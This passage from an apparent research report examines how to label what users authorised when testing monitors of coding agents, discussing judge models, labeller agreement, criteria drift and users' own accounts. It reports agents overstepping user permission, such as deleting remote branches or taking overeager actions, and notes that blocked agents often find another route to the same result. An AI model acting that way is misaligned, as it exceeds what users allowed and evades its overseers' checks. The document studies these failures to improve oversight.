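The results of Krumdick and colleagues suggest giving the judge a trusted answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects a monitor that looks for mistakes in written reasoning. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three models had written to 79 hard physics questions. Of these, 130 had no error, 83 ended in a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step. Eight models then reported, as monitors, whether each solution contained an error, and where.

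When the researchers gave the monitors the correct final answer, their average balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed. Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right final answer but a false step, the share flagged fell by 8 points, which could be chance with so few cases. A program that only compared the final answers, without reading the reasoning, would have scored 0.89.

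The researchers then took 82 of the solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that each solution's own wrong conclusion was the known correct answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had flagged 84% of these solutions with no answer to consult, and now flagged 27%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the most accurate of the monitors when working unaided, went from 83% to 19%. In 177 cases, a monitor working unaided had identified the exact step where the solution first went wrong. The monitor passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, and in only 2 when given the true one.

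The monitors also flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often when given a false answer that contradicted the solution than when given the true answer. In most of the newly flagged cases, they marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong, though the reference labels showed no fault there.

Yeadon and colleagues point out that this deference isn't necessarily irrational, since the prompt had described the answer as known to be correct. But the score then mixes the ability to check an argument with the ability to compare a conclusion to a reference answer. Reference answers can also be bad without anyone planting an error. Of the 99 questions that the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

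In a test of an intent monitor, the closest equivalent to such a key is a note about what the user wanted, such as "the user only meant local branches". A tester who shows this note to the monitor is no longer testing whether it can infer intent. The note should go to the judge instead, which needs it to produce the labels. But the physics results suggest that a strong judge may well accept a wrong note, and may give a convincing reason for doing so.

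### Where a model judge is worth using

Model judges often work well on systems that don't contain them. Umbrela and the human assessors agreed on about 92% of pairs before the re-ranking. Soboroff also quotes researchers at a commercial search engine who reported that a model's labels "proved more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff". To establish that, the researchers must have compared the model's labels with some better standard than third-party labels. An intent tester who had such a standard might also find that a model is the best third-party labeller available.

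A model judge has an advantage when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Goel and colleagues mention this as the setting in which oversight by models has recently shown promise. For example, a judge can run a program's tests without being able to write the program. But an intent monitor's task is already a check, and a judge that grades the monitor's verdict has to repeat it. The judge has more time, which should help it avoid misses caused by haste.

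The judge may also have more information than the monitor. Soboroff makes an exception to his rule for a model that has relevance information the systems under test lack, such as human judgements on the test topics. An intent judge could read the rest of the session, including a later message such as "I told you not to touch the server". But users don't always comment, and a complaint about lost work doesn't show what they had permitted.

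Finally, people can calibrate the judge. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this for each pairing of judge and model, because a judge's bias depends on which model it is grading. To calibrate a judge of intent, the tester uses a set of cases with first-person labels and counts how often the judge is wrong and how often the judge and the monitor are wrong on the same case. The judge can then label the remaining cases, though a theorem limits how many human labels this can save.

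Yeadon and colleagues used models sensibly to help label solutions. Physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions, while two models independently debated all of them. The lead author settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label, and the researchers excluded both debating models from the pool of monitors. The two sides agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79% of the cases both had covered, so the lead author knew to check the other 21%. A tester could likewise compare a judge with a monitor and send the disagreements to people, but this would not reveal cases that both had missed.

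### From questions with answers to questions of intent

Physics and finance questions have answers that don't depend on who is asking. Krumdick and colleagues left out open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog post, and dropped the 13% of cases on which their analysts reached no verdict. Cases like those probably account for a large share of an intent monitor's errors, so the specific kappa values won't carry over. The main finding probably will, since a judge that can't work out what "clean up old branches" permits can't reliably grade a monitor's answer. The remedy of having an expert write the correct answer carries over less well, because only the user can say what the user permitted, unless the tester invented the user.

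Some of the evidence on shared errors also doesn't apply directly to intent verdicts. Multiple-choice questions have several wrong options, so two models picking the same one is informative. An intent verdict is yes or no, so two models that are both wrong about a case automatically agree. For intent, it matters whether the models are wrong about the same cases, and the studies of judge panels come closer to measuring that. To measure this overlap for intent, a tester would need to know which verdicts were errors, which requires the labels that the judge was supposed to provide.

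Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well candidates' résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with labels the researchers had assigned by hand. The models tended to depart from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of roughly 0.65 between models from different companies. The models may share a bias, or some of the human ratings may be off, which would make every model appear to err in the same direction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, and the data can't separate the two explanations without an independent answer to compare against.

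In one respect, intent may be easier for model judges to label than physics, because most requests are plain and reading them takes ordinary language rather than expert knowledge. If a user types "don't push" and the agent pushes, almost any current model should label the case correctly. But the monitor should get it right too, so such cases are of little use for finding where it fails. Dietz's conditions for a trustworthy model judge include human-made material that a model could not have guessed. For intent, that material would be the user's actual answer about what they meant in cases where the transcript leaves it unclear.

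## Can researchers label what users meant?

Researchers have less in common with the monitor than another language model does, but they still work from the transcript, which may not show what the user meant. A careful procedure removes many hasty and inconsistent labels. Showing that it also brings labels closer to what users permitted is harder, because label quality is usually measured by how often labellers agree with each other.

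### The labelling procedure

Researchers first write a guideline that defines each label. They hide anything that could sway the labellers, especially the monitor's verdict. Two or more people then label the same cases without seeing each other's answers, and someone settles any disagreements, a step called adjudication.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, two experts judged 200 agent outputs using the instruction, the history, a screenshot and a written safety protocol. They saw neither the existing reference labels nor each other's judgements. They could flag a case as uncertain, and a third expert adjudicated. The researchers measured agreement before adjudication, because adjudication resolves disagreements. They deliberately included 40 borderline cases and reported agreement on those separately.

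Intent labels need a further safeguard, because a labeller who knows that an action turned out well may infer from the outcome that the request permitted it. In *MobileGrail* (2026), the labeller first sees only the request and the scenario, and states in one to three sentences what the user authorised and what boundary the agent must not cross. The labeller examines what the agent did only after writing this statement, and does not see the agent's private reasoning. Any case for intervening must rest on evidence that existed before the action. In the branch example, this order would keep Ana's later relief from influencing the label.

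Adjudicators normally see only disagreements, so a mistake that both annotators make enters the reference labels uncorrected. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which concerns safety decisions about requests that include images, partly addresses this. Two annotators agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 labels (85.5%). The researchers sent the 4,032 disagreements to adjudication, along with 932 cases where the annotators agreed but a model's independent assessment differed. Including those cases can expose some mistakes that both annotators made, but not those the model also made. It could also bias the labels towards the model's judgments, which would matter if a similar model were later tested as the monitor.

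Some researchers drop cases that are hard to label. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of risk awareness in agents, had three people label each sample and dropped eight samples, four of them because the scenario contained no clear user request. That's reasonable for a benchmark that needs one right answer per case, but in a test of an intent monitor it removes the cases the monitor is most likely to get wrong. In the earlier example of 75 plain and 25 ambiguous unauthorised actions, the monitor missed 20 of the ambiguous ones. Without the ambiguous cases, its measured false negative rate would fall from 20% to zero.

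### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can look high for no good reason. If two labellers each marked 95% of actions as authorised at random, they would agree about 90% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p*ₒ be the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Then

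κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two researchers label 100 actions.

| | Second researcher: unauthorised | Second researcher: authorised |
|---|---|---|
| **First researcher: unauthorised** | 12 | 8 |
| **First researcher: authorised** | 8 | 72 |

The two labellers agree on 84 of the 100 actions, so their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.84. Each marks 20% as unauthorised. By chance, both would say "unauthorised" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and "authorised" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If each had marked half the actions as unauthorised, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. It's therefore risky to compare kappas between studies with different mixes of cases.

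The formula uses only those four counts, and none of them records what the user permitted. Suppose the 84 agreed labels are right, all 16 disputed actions followed vague requests to "clean up", and the users had permitted none of the 16. Then 28 actions are unauthorised, and each researcher has labelled 20 of them correctly. The researchers then meet, decide that a request to clean up covers whatever the cleaning needs, and mark all 16 as authorised. Kappa rises to 1, but each researcher now misses 16 of the 28 unauthorised actions instead of 8. If they had marked all 16 as unauthorised instead, kappa would also be 1, and every label would be right.

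Missing context can produce the same result even when the researchers don't meet. A user might forbid pushes in a message that Claude Code later drops when it condenses the session. Two researchers who read only the condensed version will then probably both mark a push as authorised, and the monitor will probably allow it too.

### How well labellers agree about intent

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied what people want when they tag Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, in a public thread. Google's Gemma 3 sorted 169,137 prompts into nine intents, including verification, debate, humour and harassment. To check the model, two research assistants labelled 500 prompts together with Grok's replies. Their kappa was 0.67 for intent and 0.56 for topic.

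Gemma's balanced accuracy against the assistants' intent labels averaged 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. Gemma could reach that average while missing many of the prompts that belong to a category, because with nine categories most prompts lie outside any given one and are fairly easy to rule out. If it ruled those out correctly 95% of the time, an average of 0.77 would mean that it recognised only about 58% of the prompts that belonged to a typical category.

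Bobek and colleagues also used Gemma to translate the non-English posts for the assistants, which weakens the check. Just over half of the prompts in the full dataset were not in English. If Gemma missed the sarcasm in a Portuguese post, its translation may have hidden it from the assistants, and all three would then agree on the wrong intent. Even in English, "Is this true?" may be a sincere question or a taunt, and the study didn't ask the people who wrote the prompts what they meant.

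Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, give some idea of how much a labeller gains from seeing the user's next message. To build a model that imitates users, they classified messages from real chats by what each one does in the conversation, such as opening a new task, amending the current one or correcting the assistant. Three experts independently labelled 1,315 messages without seeing the automatic labels. The researchers then tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, against the expert labels. It matched them 87.9% of the time (kappa 0.82) when it saw the message, and 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.60) when it had to predict the label from only the preceding conversation and a profile of the user.

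So the next message contained information that the model couldn't recover from the earlier conversation. This gives a labeller who reads the whole session an advantage over a monitor, which has to decide before the user reacts. The advantage is probably smaller for labelling permission, because a later complaint about a deletion is only indirect evidence of what the user had allowed, whereas in this study the next message was itself what had to be classified. Wang and colleagues also note that a wrong prediction can still be reasonable, because a user could plausibly have done several things next.

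Agreement was far worse in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026). Three annotators read the same 56 actions from one run of a coding agent and marked where someone should have stepped in. They shared a written rubric with three kinds of intervention: pause, reflect and clarify. One annotator first marked 53 of the 56 as needing clarification. Modgil discarded that attempt and had the annotator start again with a clearer brief.

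In the final labels, the three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions, but never all flagged the same one. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05, barely above chance, and the pairwise kappas were 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18. The pair with the highest kappa gave the same verdict on 48 actions (86%), but mostly because both flagged so few, so raw agreement is misleading. Modgil concludes that intervention timing is a "low-reliability construct" and that one annotator's labels are an unsuitable target for a monitor.

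One run and three annotators can't show how common such disagreement is. Whether someone should step in at action 33 is also a different question from whether the user authorised it. A user often did or didn't permit a given command, but the question of when to step in may have no answer beyond the opinions of competent people. Still, a tester who collected labels from only one of these annotators would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

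Agreement can be much higher on related questions. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators labelled 2,264 actions by computer-use agents as either fitting the task or belonging to one of three kinds of misalignment. Their Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.84. Agreement also depends on how specific the categories are. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), two people who labelled 90 excerpts from agent transcripts reached a kappa of 0.81 on broad types of action but only 0.44 on the subtypes. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses broad categories of user intent, partly to keep the labelling reliable.

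Broad categories work for a survey of what people ask chatbots, though an intent monitor usually needs finer ones. Nearly everyone would agree that the user in the branch case wanted a tidier repository, but the monitor has to decide whether the request covered branches on a shared server.

### Criteria drift

Labellers can also change their standard while they work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built a tool that helps developers create automatic checks on a language model's output, and watched nine practitioners use it. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered many of their criteria by grading.

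The drift took two forms. Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of them had required every name extracted from a tweet to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most names. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said of a different criterion. Several went back to change earlier grades. One instead marked an output as bad, on two occasions, only to stay consistent with previous grades. That habit would make labels look more reliable without making them more accurate.

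A developer deciding what counts as a good summary sets the standard, so a changed criterion may be a better one. Authorisation is different because what Ben permitted was settled when he typed his request, and a researcher reading 50 more transcripts doesn't change it. If a researcher labels case 3 one way and a matching case 300 the other way, one of the labels is wrong. Kappa will reflect the error only if the second labeller hasn't drifted in the same direction.

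Later researchers have treated drift in different ways. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of it is genuine refinement and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs on the screen. It finds the second possibility more worrying in domain experts than in lay users, because experts are supposed to bring criteria from their own knowledge. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool built on the premise that people find their criteria by looking at outputs. *RubricCraft* (2026) holds the judge fixed and looks for defects in the written specification.

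*MobileGrail* fixes the scope of each case before the labeller sees what the agent did. This guards against hindsight, but labellers may not anticipate every boundary that will matter. A sensible compromise is to revise the guideline on a pilot set, then freeze it and label fresh cases. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a study of AI judges, Han and Kim (2026) split their material this way, using a fifth to find and rewrite unclear clauses and the rest for evaluation.

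### Labelling by written rule

When labellers keep disagreeing about what users meant, researchers often replace the question with a written rule on what counts as authorised. The rule tends to raise agreement because it settles doubtful cases in advance, but it may not settle them as the user would.

Suppose a user runs code that the assistant wrote and pastes back the error message without comment. The user probably means that the code is broken. But under the guideline used by Wang and colleagues, a bare error log doesn't count as a correction unless something ties it to the assistant's earlier output, and a message that mainly provides logs counts as supplying information. The model and the experts worked from the same definitions, so they could agree that the message supplies information, whatever the user meant.

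In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write a separate "authorization contract" for every case. It contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions that would exceed the authorisation. In one case, the user wants help with a compilation error and allows the agent to consult a forum, but not to post there from the user's account. To label a run, a judge only has to check whether the agent did anything on the list.

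That's much easier than working out what the user wanted, but whoever wrote the list already had to do that. Zhang and colleagues reduce the guesswork by starting from 44 documented cases in which an outside source supports the view that the agent overstepped. The list is still incomplete, so a run passes if the agent exceeds its instructions in a way the list doesn't cover. Qu and colleagues apply their rules with a program that labels a run overeager if it triggers at least one trap, such as deleting a particular credentials file. When they had 50 runs labelled again, kappa was 0.73, and the program had missed none of the overeager runs. This supports the program's accuracy, but the relabelling didn't consult a real user either.

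General rules leave more room for disagreement. Two labellers can accept the wording of Anthropic's `soft_deny` rules and still disagree about whether "tidy up the server" specifically describes deleting remote branches. They are then disagreeing about how to interpret "specifically" rather than about what the user meant.

The study by Han and Kim comes closest to directly testing whether clearer rules make better labels. Five AI judges graded news summaries, an editor model rewrote the grading guideline clauses they had disagreed on most, and the judges then graded using the new text. The judges' agreement with one another (alpha) rose by 0.07, from 0.58. Rewriting other, randomly chosen clauses had little effect, so targeting the disputed ones did help. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough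 to meet the thresholds set in advance.

These judges were models evaluating summaries, so human labellers of intent might do better. They could also do worse, because the human raters had at least worked from the original version of the guideline, while a user who types "clean up old branches" has probably never read the labellers' rule.

In the earlier example, the two researchers had agreed to count clean-up requests as permission, so only 12 of the 28 unauthorised actions were labelled correctly. A monitor that follows the same rule blocks those 12 and lets the other 16 through. Its measured false negative rate is 0%, but the true rate is 57%. A strict rule can hide the opposite error, where the monitor blocks an action the user authorised. If a user with only one branch types "You can force-push", they almost certainly meant that branch, but a labeller who follows Anthropic's policy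 will count a block as correct.

In both cases the test measures how well the monitor follows the rule. This is useful because monitors sometimes fail to follow it. Auto mode misread "clean up the PR", for example, and labellers who applied the policy carefully would have caught the mistake. If a company decides that only explicit permission counts, as Anthropic largely has, following the rule is most of what it wants to measure. But this is a good measure for users only as far as the policy matches what they think they are permitting.

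### What researcher labels can support

Researchers' labels are most reliable when the difficulty is technical, such as working out what a script deletes, or when the user's words leave little doubt. If a user says "don't touch that folder" and the monitor allows a deletion there, almost anyone would say it made a mistake. For vaguer requests, the labels show only whether the monitor makes the same decisions as careful readers applying a stated rule. They are more convincing if the researchers publish that rule and report how often the labelers agreed before resolving their differences.

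If the tester keeps the disagreements, they also show how widely the monitor's false negative rate could range. In the original table, both researchers marked 12 actions as unauthorised and they disagreed on 16. If the monitor blocks 10 of the 12 and 4 of the 16, its false negative rate on the agreed cases alone is 2 in 12, or 17%. If the four disputed actions it blocked were unauthorised and the other disputed actions were fine, the rate is 2 in 16, or 12.5%. If instead the 12 disputed actions it let through were the unauthorised ones, the rate is 14 in 24, or 58%.

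Reporting "between 12.5% and 58%" is less impressive than reporting "17%", but easier to defend. The true figure could still fall outside that range, because the range assumes that the researchers were right wherever they agreed. Having more researchers read the same transcripts may not narrow it much. The users who made the requests could settle many of the 16 cases, if they remember what they meant.

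## Can users say afterwards what they meant?

A user who typed "clean up old branches" knows whether they meant to include branches on the server and whether they expected to approve a list first, even if the transcript shows neither. They are also the person whose permission the agent needed. A reference label from the user, called a first-person label, therefore avoids the inference that makes other labels circular, but only if the user remembers what they permitted and doesn't infer it from the log.

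### How testers collect first-person labels

A tester can ask users to review a recording of their session. The psychologist William Ickes developed a procedure like this for conversations, and Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) used a version of it in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*. Pairs of students argued on camera for eight minutes about the most influential films of the past decade. Some of them then watched the tape, stopped it wherever they had had a thought or feeling, and wrote it down. They were told to report only what they distinctly remembered from the conversation, and to leave out anything that first occurred to them while watching. With a coding agent, the user would review the log instead of a tape, stopping at each risky command to say whether they had permitted it at that point in the session.

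Asking a few questions after the task takes less work. In *Reliability and validity of query intent assessments* (Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2013), 11 academics installed a browser plugin that logged their Google searches. Now and then, when they chose to, they labelled the searches they had made in the previous 48 hours. *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent* (Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues, 2012) had participants label each query by what they had hoped to find with it, which directs their attention to the moment of the search rather than its outcome.

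Participants in the 2013 study could skip any query they didn't want to share, and the number they labelled varied widely (mean 55, standard deviation 73). Developers would probably want to skip sessions too, because a coding log can contain passwords, confidential code and embarrassing mistakes. The skipped sessions may well be the ones where the agent did something it shouldn't have.

The easiest labels to collect come from what users already do during a session, such as denying a permission prompt, interrupting the agent, undoing its work or complaining. These labels don't depend on users remembering later what they meant. Some of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test set are ones that employees denied.

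### Comparing users with outsiders

Verberne and colleagues tested how well an outsider can label someone else's search. Four of the researchers labelled the participants' 605 queries on the form the participants had used, with at least two of them labelling each query. The table gives the average Cohen's kappa they reported between two outsiders, and between an outsider and the person who typed the query.

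| What the labeller judged | Outsider and outsider | Outsider and searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Whether the searcher wanted information, a particular site or a transaction | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Type of material wanted (text, image, video, map) | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| How much the authority of the source matters | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| How much the date matters | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| How much the location matters | 0.69 | 0.41 |
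| How specific the results should be | 0.26 | 0.05 |

On six of the seven questions, outsiders agreed with each other more than with the searcher. The gap was widest on how much the date matters, where outsiders agreed moderately with each other (kappa 0.48) but matched the searchers' own labels only slightly better than chance. A tester who saw only the agreement between outsiders might have accepted their labels.

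The outsiders had little information beyond the query itself. Searchers marked 90 queries as highly dependent on the date, but only two of those contained a word about time. They marked 33 as searches for images, including "photosynthesis", and none of those contained a word such as "picture". Two outsiders could therefore agree that the person who typed "photosynthesis" wanted an article and both be wrong.

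This is the most direct evidence that agreement between outside labellers can be a poor guide to what a user meant, but it comes from only 11 people, all colleagues of the researchers. It also doesn't prove that the outsiders were at fault. They had helped write the labelling scheme, so they probably understood its categories better than the searchers, and kappa falls whichever side misapplies them. *Reliability and validity of query intent assessments* recommends using searchers' own labels as test data, which assumes that searchers can use the form correctly.

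Users sometimes can't say afterwards what they meant. *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (2012) compared crowdworkers who classified strangers' queries with searchers who answered questions about a query they had just entered. Neither group produced satisfying labels, and the researchers concluded that both had poorly understood the classification task despite detailed instructions. Testers of intent monitors can avoid some of this trouble by asking questions like "Had you allowed the agent to delete branches on the server?", which are easier to answer than questions about the "specificity" of a search.

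In *Task Behaviors During Web Search* (2009), Russell, Tang and colleagues also compared outsiders' labels with users' own. Researchers labelled 700 complete web sessions by hand, and then 23 searchers labelled 252 days of their own sessions. Russell and colleagues concluded that the searchers' labels were the most accurate, and that an outside observer has great difficulty telling what the user's goal was or where one task ends and the next begins. Task boundaries matter for permission too. If a user allows a force push while fixing one bug and then moves on to another, an outsider who misses the change of task may assume the permission also covers the second bug.

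Calling the searchers' labels the most accurate assumes that searchers know their own goals. That's plausible for web searches, but comparing two sets of labels can't show whether it's true.

### Guessing what someone was thinking

In the second half of Ickes's procedure, other people guess the thoughts that the person on the tape reported. Hall and Schmid Mast showed 197 students 16 short excerpts from six people's conversations. Two coders scored each guess from 0 to 2 by how closely it matched the report. The average total was 6.87 out of a possible 32, or 21%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy*, accuracy in Ickes's research falls between 25% and 35%, and people are poor judges of their own accuracy.

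These low scores suggest that a researcher's confidence in reading a stranger is weak evidence that the reading is right. But the scores don't measure the share of intent labels that outsiders get right. Some of the students saw a silent video, which lowered the average because words contributed most to accuracy. Passing thoughts such as "Stop going so fast" are also harder to guess than whether someone has permitted a deletion.

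Using coders can bring third-party judgement back in at the last step. When one person had reported feeling "BORED!", a guess of "calm, just listening; no emotion" earned half marks. The two coders' scores correlated well (a median of 0.80 across the excerpts), but they still had to decide what counts as the same thought. Free-text answers create the same problem for someone testing an intent monitor. If a user writes "I just wanted the old stuff gone", someone has to decide whether that covers the remote branches, which is close to what the monitor had to infer. A yes-or-no question about the particular command avoids this step, but it may suggest an answer the user would not have given unprompted.

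An outsider can also do well on average without understanding each user. In an older test of empathy, people predicted how a new acquaintance would rate his or her own personality. According to the encyclopedia, a person could score well just by knowing how people of that type usually describe themselves. Similarly, a labeller who knows what most developers mean by "clean up" will label most users' intent correctly. The labels will tend to be wrong for users who meant something unusual, and the monitor is probably wrong for those users too.

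When the user isn't available, someone who knows them may be the next best labeller. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* cites a 1992 study by Stinson and Ickes in which male friends guessed each other's thoughts more accurately than strangers did. A teammate who knows that Ben always checks a list before deleting anything has evidence that a paid annotator lacks.

### Recent datasets built on users' own records

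*IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Highlight-Intent dataset, for which 23 people read 19 articles and highlighted passages. Each of the 3,297 highlights is labelled with one of 12 reading intents, such as wanting a term explained. Given the article and the highlight, Google's Gemini 3 Flash picked the recorded intent 32% of the time. This rose to 40% when it could also look up the same reader's earlier highlights and their intents. A smaller model trained for the task reached 51%.

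The gain from a reader's history suggests that part of the intent depends on the reader and can't be recovered from the passage. A tester could therefore ask each user about a few of their actions and give those answers to whoever labels the rest. With 12 categories, though, the same reader might label two similar highlights differently, which no model could predict, so the low scores don't measure how hard it is to infer a reader's intent.

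*Quick on the Uptake* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents MobileIAR, a dataset for agents that operate phones. Nine people carried out 945 instructions on their own phones, and each recorded action serves as the label for what that person wanted. Groups of three annotators then listed every other action that would have been correct at each step. An agent can therefore take a correct action that differs from the user's. For English-speaking users, an agent built on GPT-4o took a correct action in 37% of steps but matched the user's own action in only 31%.

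The dataset's 40 users consist of nine real people and 31 synthetic users. A language model wrote the synthetic users' profiles and adapted the nine people's recordings to fit. Three annotators gave a sample of the results 4.3 out of 5 for consistency with the profiles, but no real person could confirm what a synthetic user had meant.

Even for the nine real people, a recorded action is a poor label for what the user authorised, because it shows one thing the user would do and users usually permit more than that. Someone who orders dinner through one app may not mind if the agent uses another. The researchers also encouraged participants to choose methods that showed their personal preferences, which probably makes their choices look more distinctive than usual.

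First-person labels also apply only to the actions the user saw. If the tester runs the same task with a new agent, it will take different actions, and the old labels won't cover them. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tries to solve this by building a simulated user from each recorded coding session. An AI judge compared the simulator's replies with the real user's recorded replies at the same points and scored them an average of 53 out of 100 for similarity in content and style, the best of the simulators tested. When the simulator steered new agents through the sessions, it asked in 52% of the runs examined for work that the real user had never requested. Such a simulator may be good enough to compare agents, but its verdict on a deletion would still be a third-party label.

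The researchers also worked with 16 real developers, who supplied their own sessions and read simulated replays of them with three different agents. Fourteen then changed how they ranked the agents. So at least some developers will review a session, but reading the replays changed what they thought. That is a problem for authorisation labels, which have to record what the user had permitted before the review.

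### Where users' own accounts go wrong

People can sincerely give false explanations of their own behaviour. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that when people say why they did something, they often rely on a plausible theory of what causes such behaviour. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Before some of the explanations, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs. Participants usually failed to notice the swap, an effect called choice blindness, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down.

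A user who reviews a log could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose Ana no longer remembers whether she had thought about the server. She reads her instruction, "clean up old branches", sees that remote branches were then deleted, and concludes that she must have meant those too. She has inferred this from the transcript, with no more evidence than the monitor had, but the tester will record her answer as a first-person label.

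Testers can therefore ask what the user had permitted but not why, because reasons seem especially easy to invent. They can accept "I don't remember" as an answer. They should also hide the monitor's verdict, since a user who learns that a safety system blocked a command may decide that they would never have allowed it.

Knowing the outcome can also change a user's answer, and this is harder to deal with. Ana was glad to lose the dead branches, so she may say she had allowed the deletion. Carla had told the agent not to ask, but after a colleague lost work she may remember giving a narrower permission. In *MobileGrail*, outside labellers decide what the user authorised before they see what the agent did, but a user who lived through the session already knows. The tester can stop the replay at the proposed command and ask about that moment, but the only sure protection is to ask before the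 command runs. Asking then may change what the user does next.

Some users will have no intent to report. If a user never considered whether "old branches" included the ones on the server, a form that offers only "yes" and "no" will still get an answer, which the user makes up on the spot. A better form would separate the questions:

- When you typed the request, had you thought about branches on the server?
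- Had you given the agent permission to delete them without checking with you?
- Now that you know what happened, are you content with it?

These questions follow the earlier distinction between what a user meant, authorised and endorses. The second question supplies the label, and the others help the tester see when the user has confused giving permission for an action with having planned it or being relieved by the result. If many users hadn't thought about the point, the tester has to decide by rule whether the request covered it. Under Anthropic's rule the deletion would be unauthorised, but another company might choose a different rule, so it makes sense to report those cases separately.

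### Push-back during the session

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users pushed back in about half of all turns, interrupting the agent in 4.5% and correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure in 45.7%.

Push-back is only indirect evidence of what a user authorised. Most complaints about code concern whether it works, and a user can reject a bad fix that they had authorised the agent to attempt. *SWE-chat* also contains about nine tool calls for every user message, so "no, undo that" may not identify which call went too far. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort the messages into corrections, rejections and failure reports. They checked candidate models against human experts before choosing one, but the labels still depend on a third party's interpretation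 of the user's reaction. The developers were also early adopters working in public repositories, and other users may complain more or less often.

A user's failure to correct an inference is even harder to interpret. In *ITO*, Hu, Sumpter and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that infers what each open page is for and files it with related pages. In a two-week trial, 11 participants corrected an average of 2.5% of its filing decisions. Hu and colleagues don't report the other 97.5% as accurate, because participants may have missed mistakes or tolerated borderline ones. They did not test the accuracy of the filing, and suggest that future participants label the decisions against the grouping they had intended.

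The interviews from their earlier laboratory study suggest another reason users stay silent. Participants said they felt in control because they could correct the system, whether or not they did. A developer who knows that version control can restore a file might also leave an unwanted edit uncorrected. In *SWE-chat*, users kept more of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything (65%) than when they shared the writing with it (56%), and Baumann and colleagues warn that this could reflect either better code or less scrutiny.

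Unnoticed actions can badly distort a monitor's measured error rates. Suppose a monitor silently records its verdicts and blocks nothing while agents take 1,000 actions, 100 of them unauthorised. Users notice and report 40 of the unauthorised actions and never notice the other 60. The monitor flags 36 of the reported actions and 30 of the unnoticed ones. It misses 34 of the 100, so its actual false negative rate is 34%. A tester who treats every unreported action as authorised will measure a false negative rate of 4 in 40, or 10%, and will count the 30 correct flags on unnoticed actions as false positives.

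Users have even less chance to supply labels if the monitor blocks actions. When auto mode blocks a command, the agent often finds another route, and the user may never think about whether they would have allowed the first one. User reports therefore mostly concern actions the monitor allowed, and are little help in estimating how many blocks were mistakes. To find that out, the tester has to show users a random sample of blocked actions and ask about each, along with a sample of the actions that ran without complaint.

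### Approval at the prompt

A permission prompt seems to solve most of these problems, because the user decides about one specific command before it runs, without knowing the outcome. Coding agents have collected huge numbers of these decisions, and treating every approval as an "authorised" label and every denial as an "unauthorised" one would be convenient.

Anthropic's approval rates of 93% and 97% are not enough to show that users ignore the prompts, but Pik (2026) writes on the blog of the security company Backslash that developers approve 93% of prompts "without reading them".

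Many actions run without any decision from the user. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were very broad. About 43% of users had one that permits any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips all permission checks. A user with a rule for all Python programs has formally permitted a Python script that deletes a database, but it would be strange to treat that rule as evidence that they wanted the database deleted.

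Anthropic directly tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts, in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command could not run, and the research company that recruited the testers recorded whether each tester approved it.

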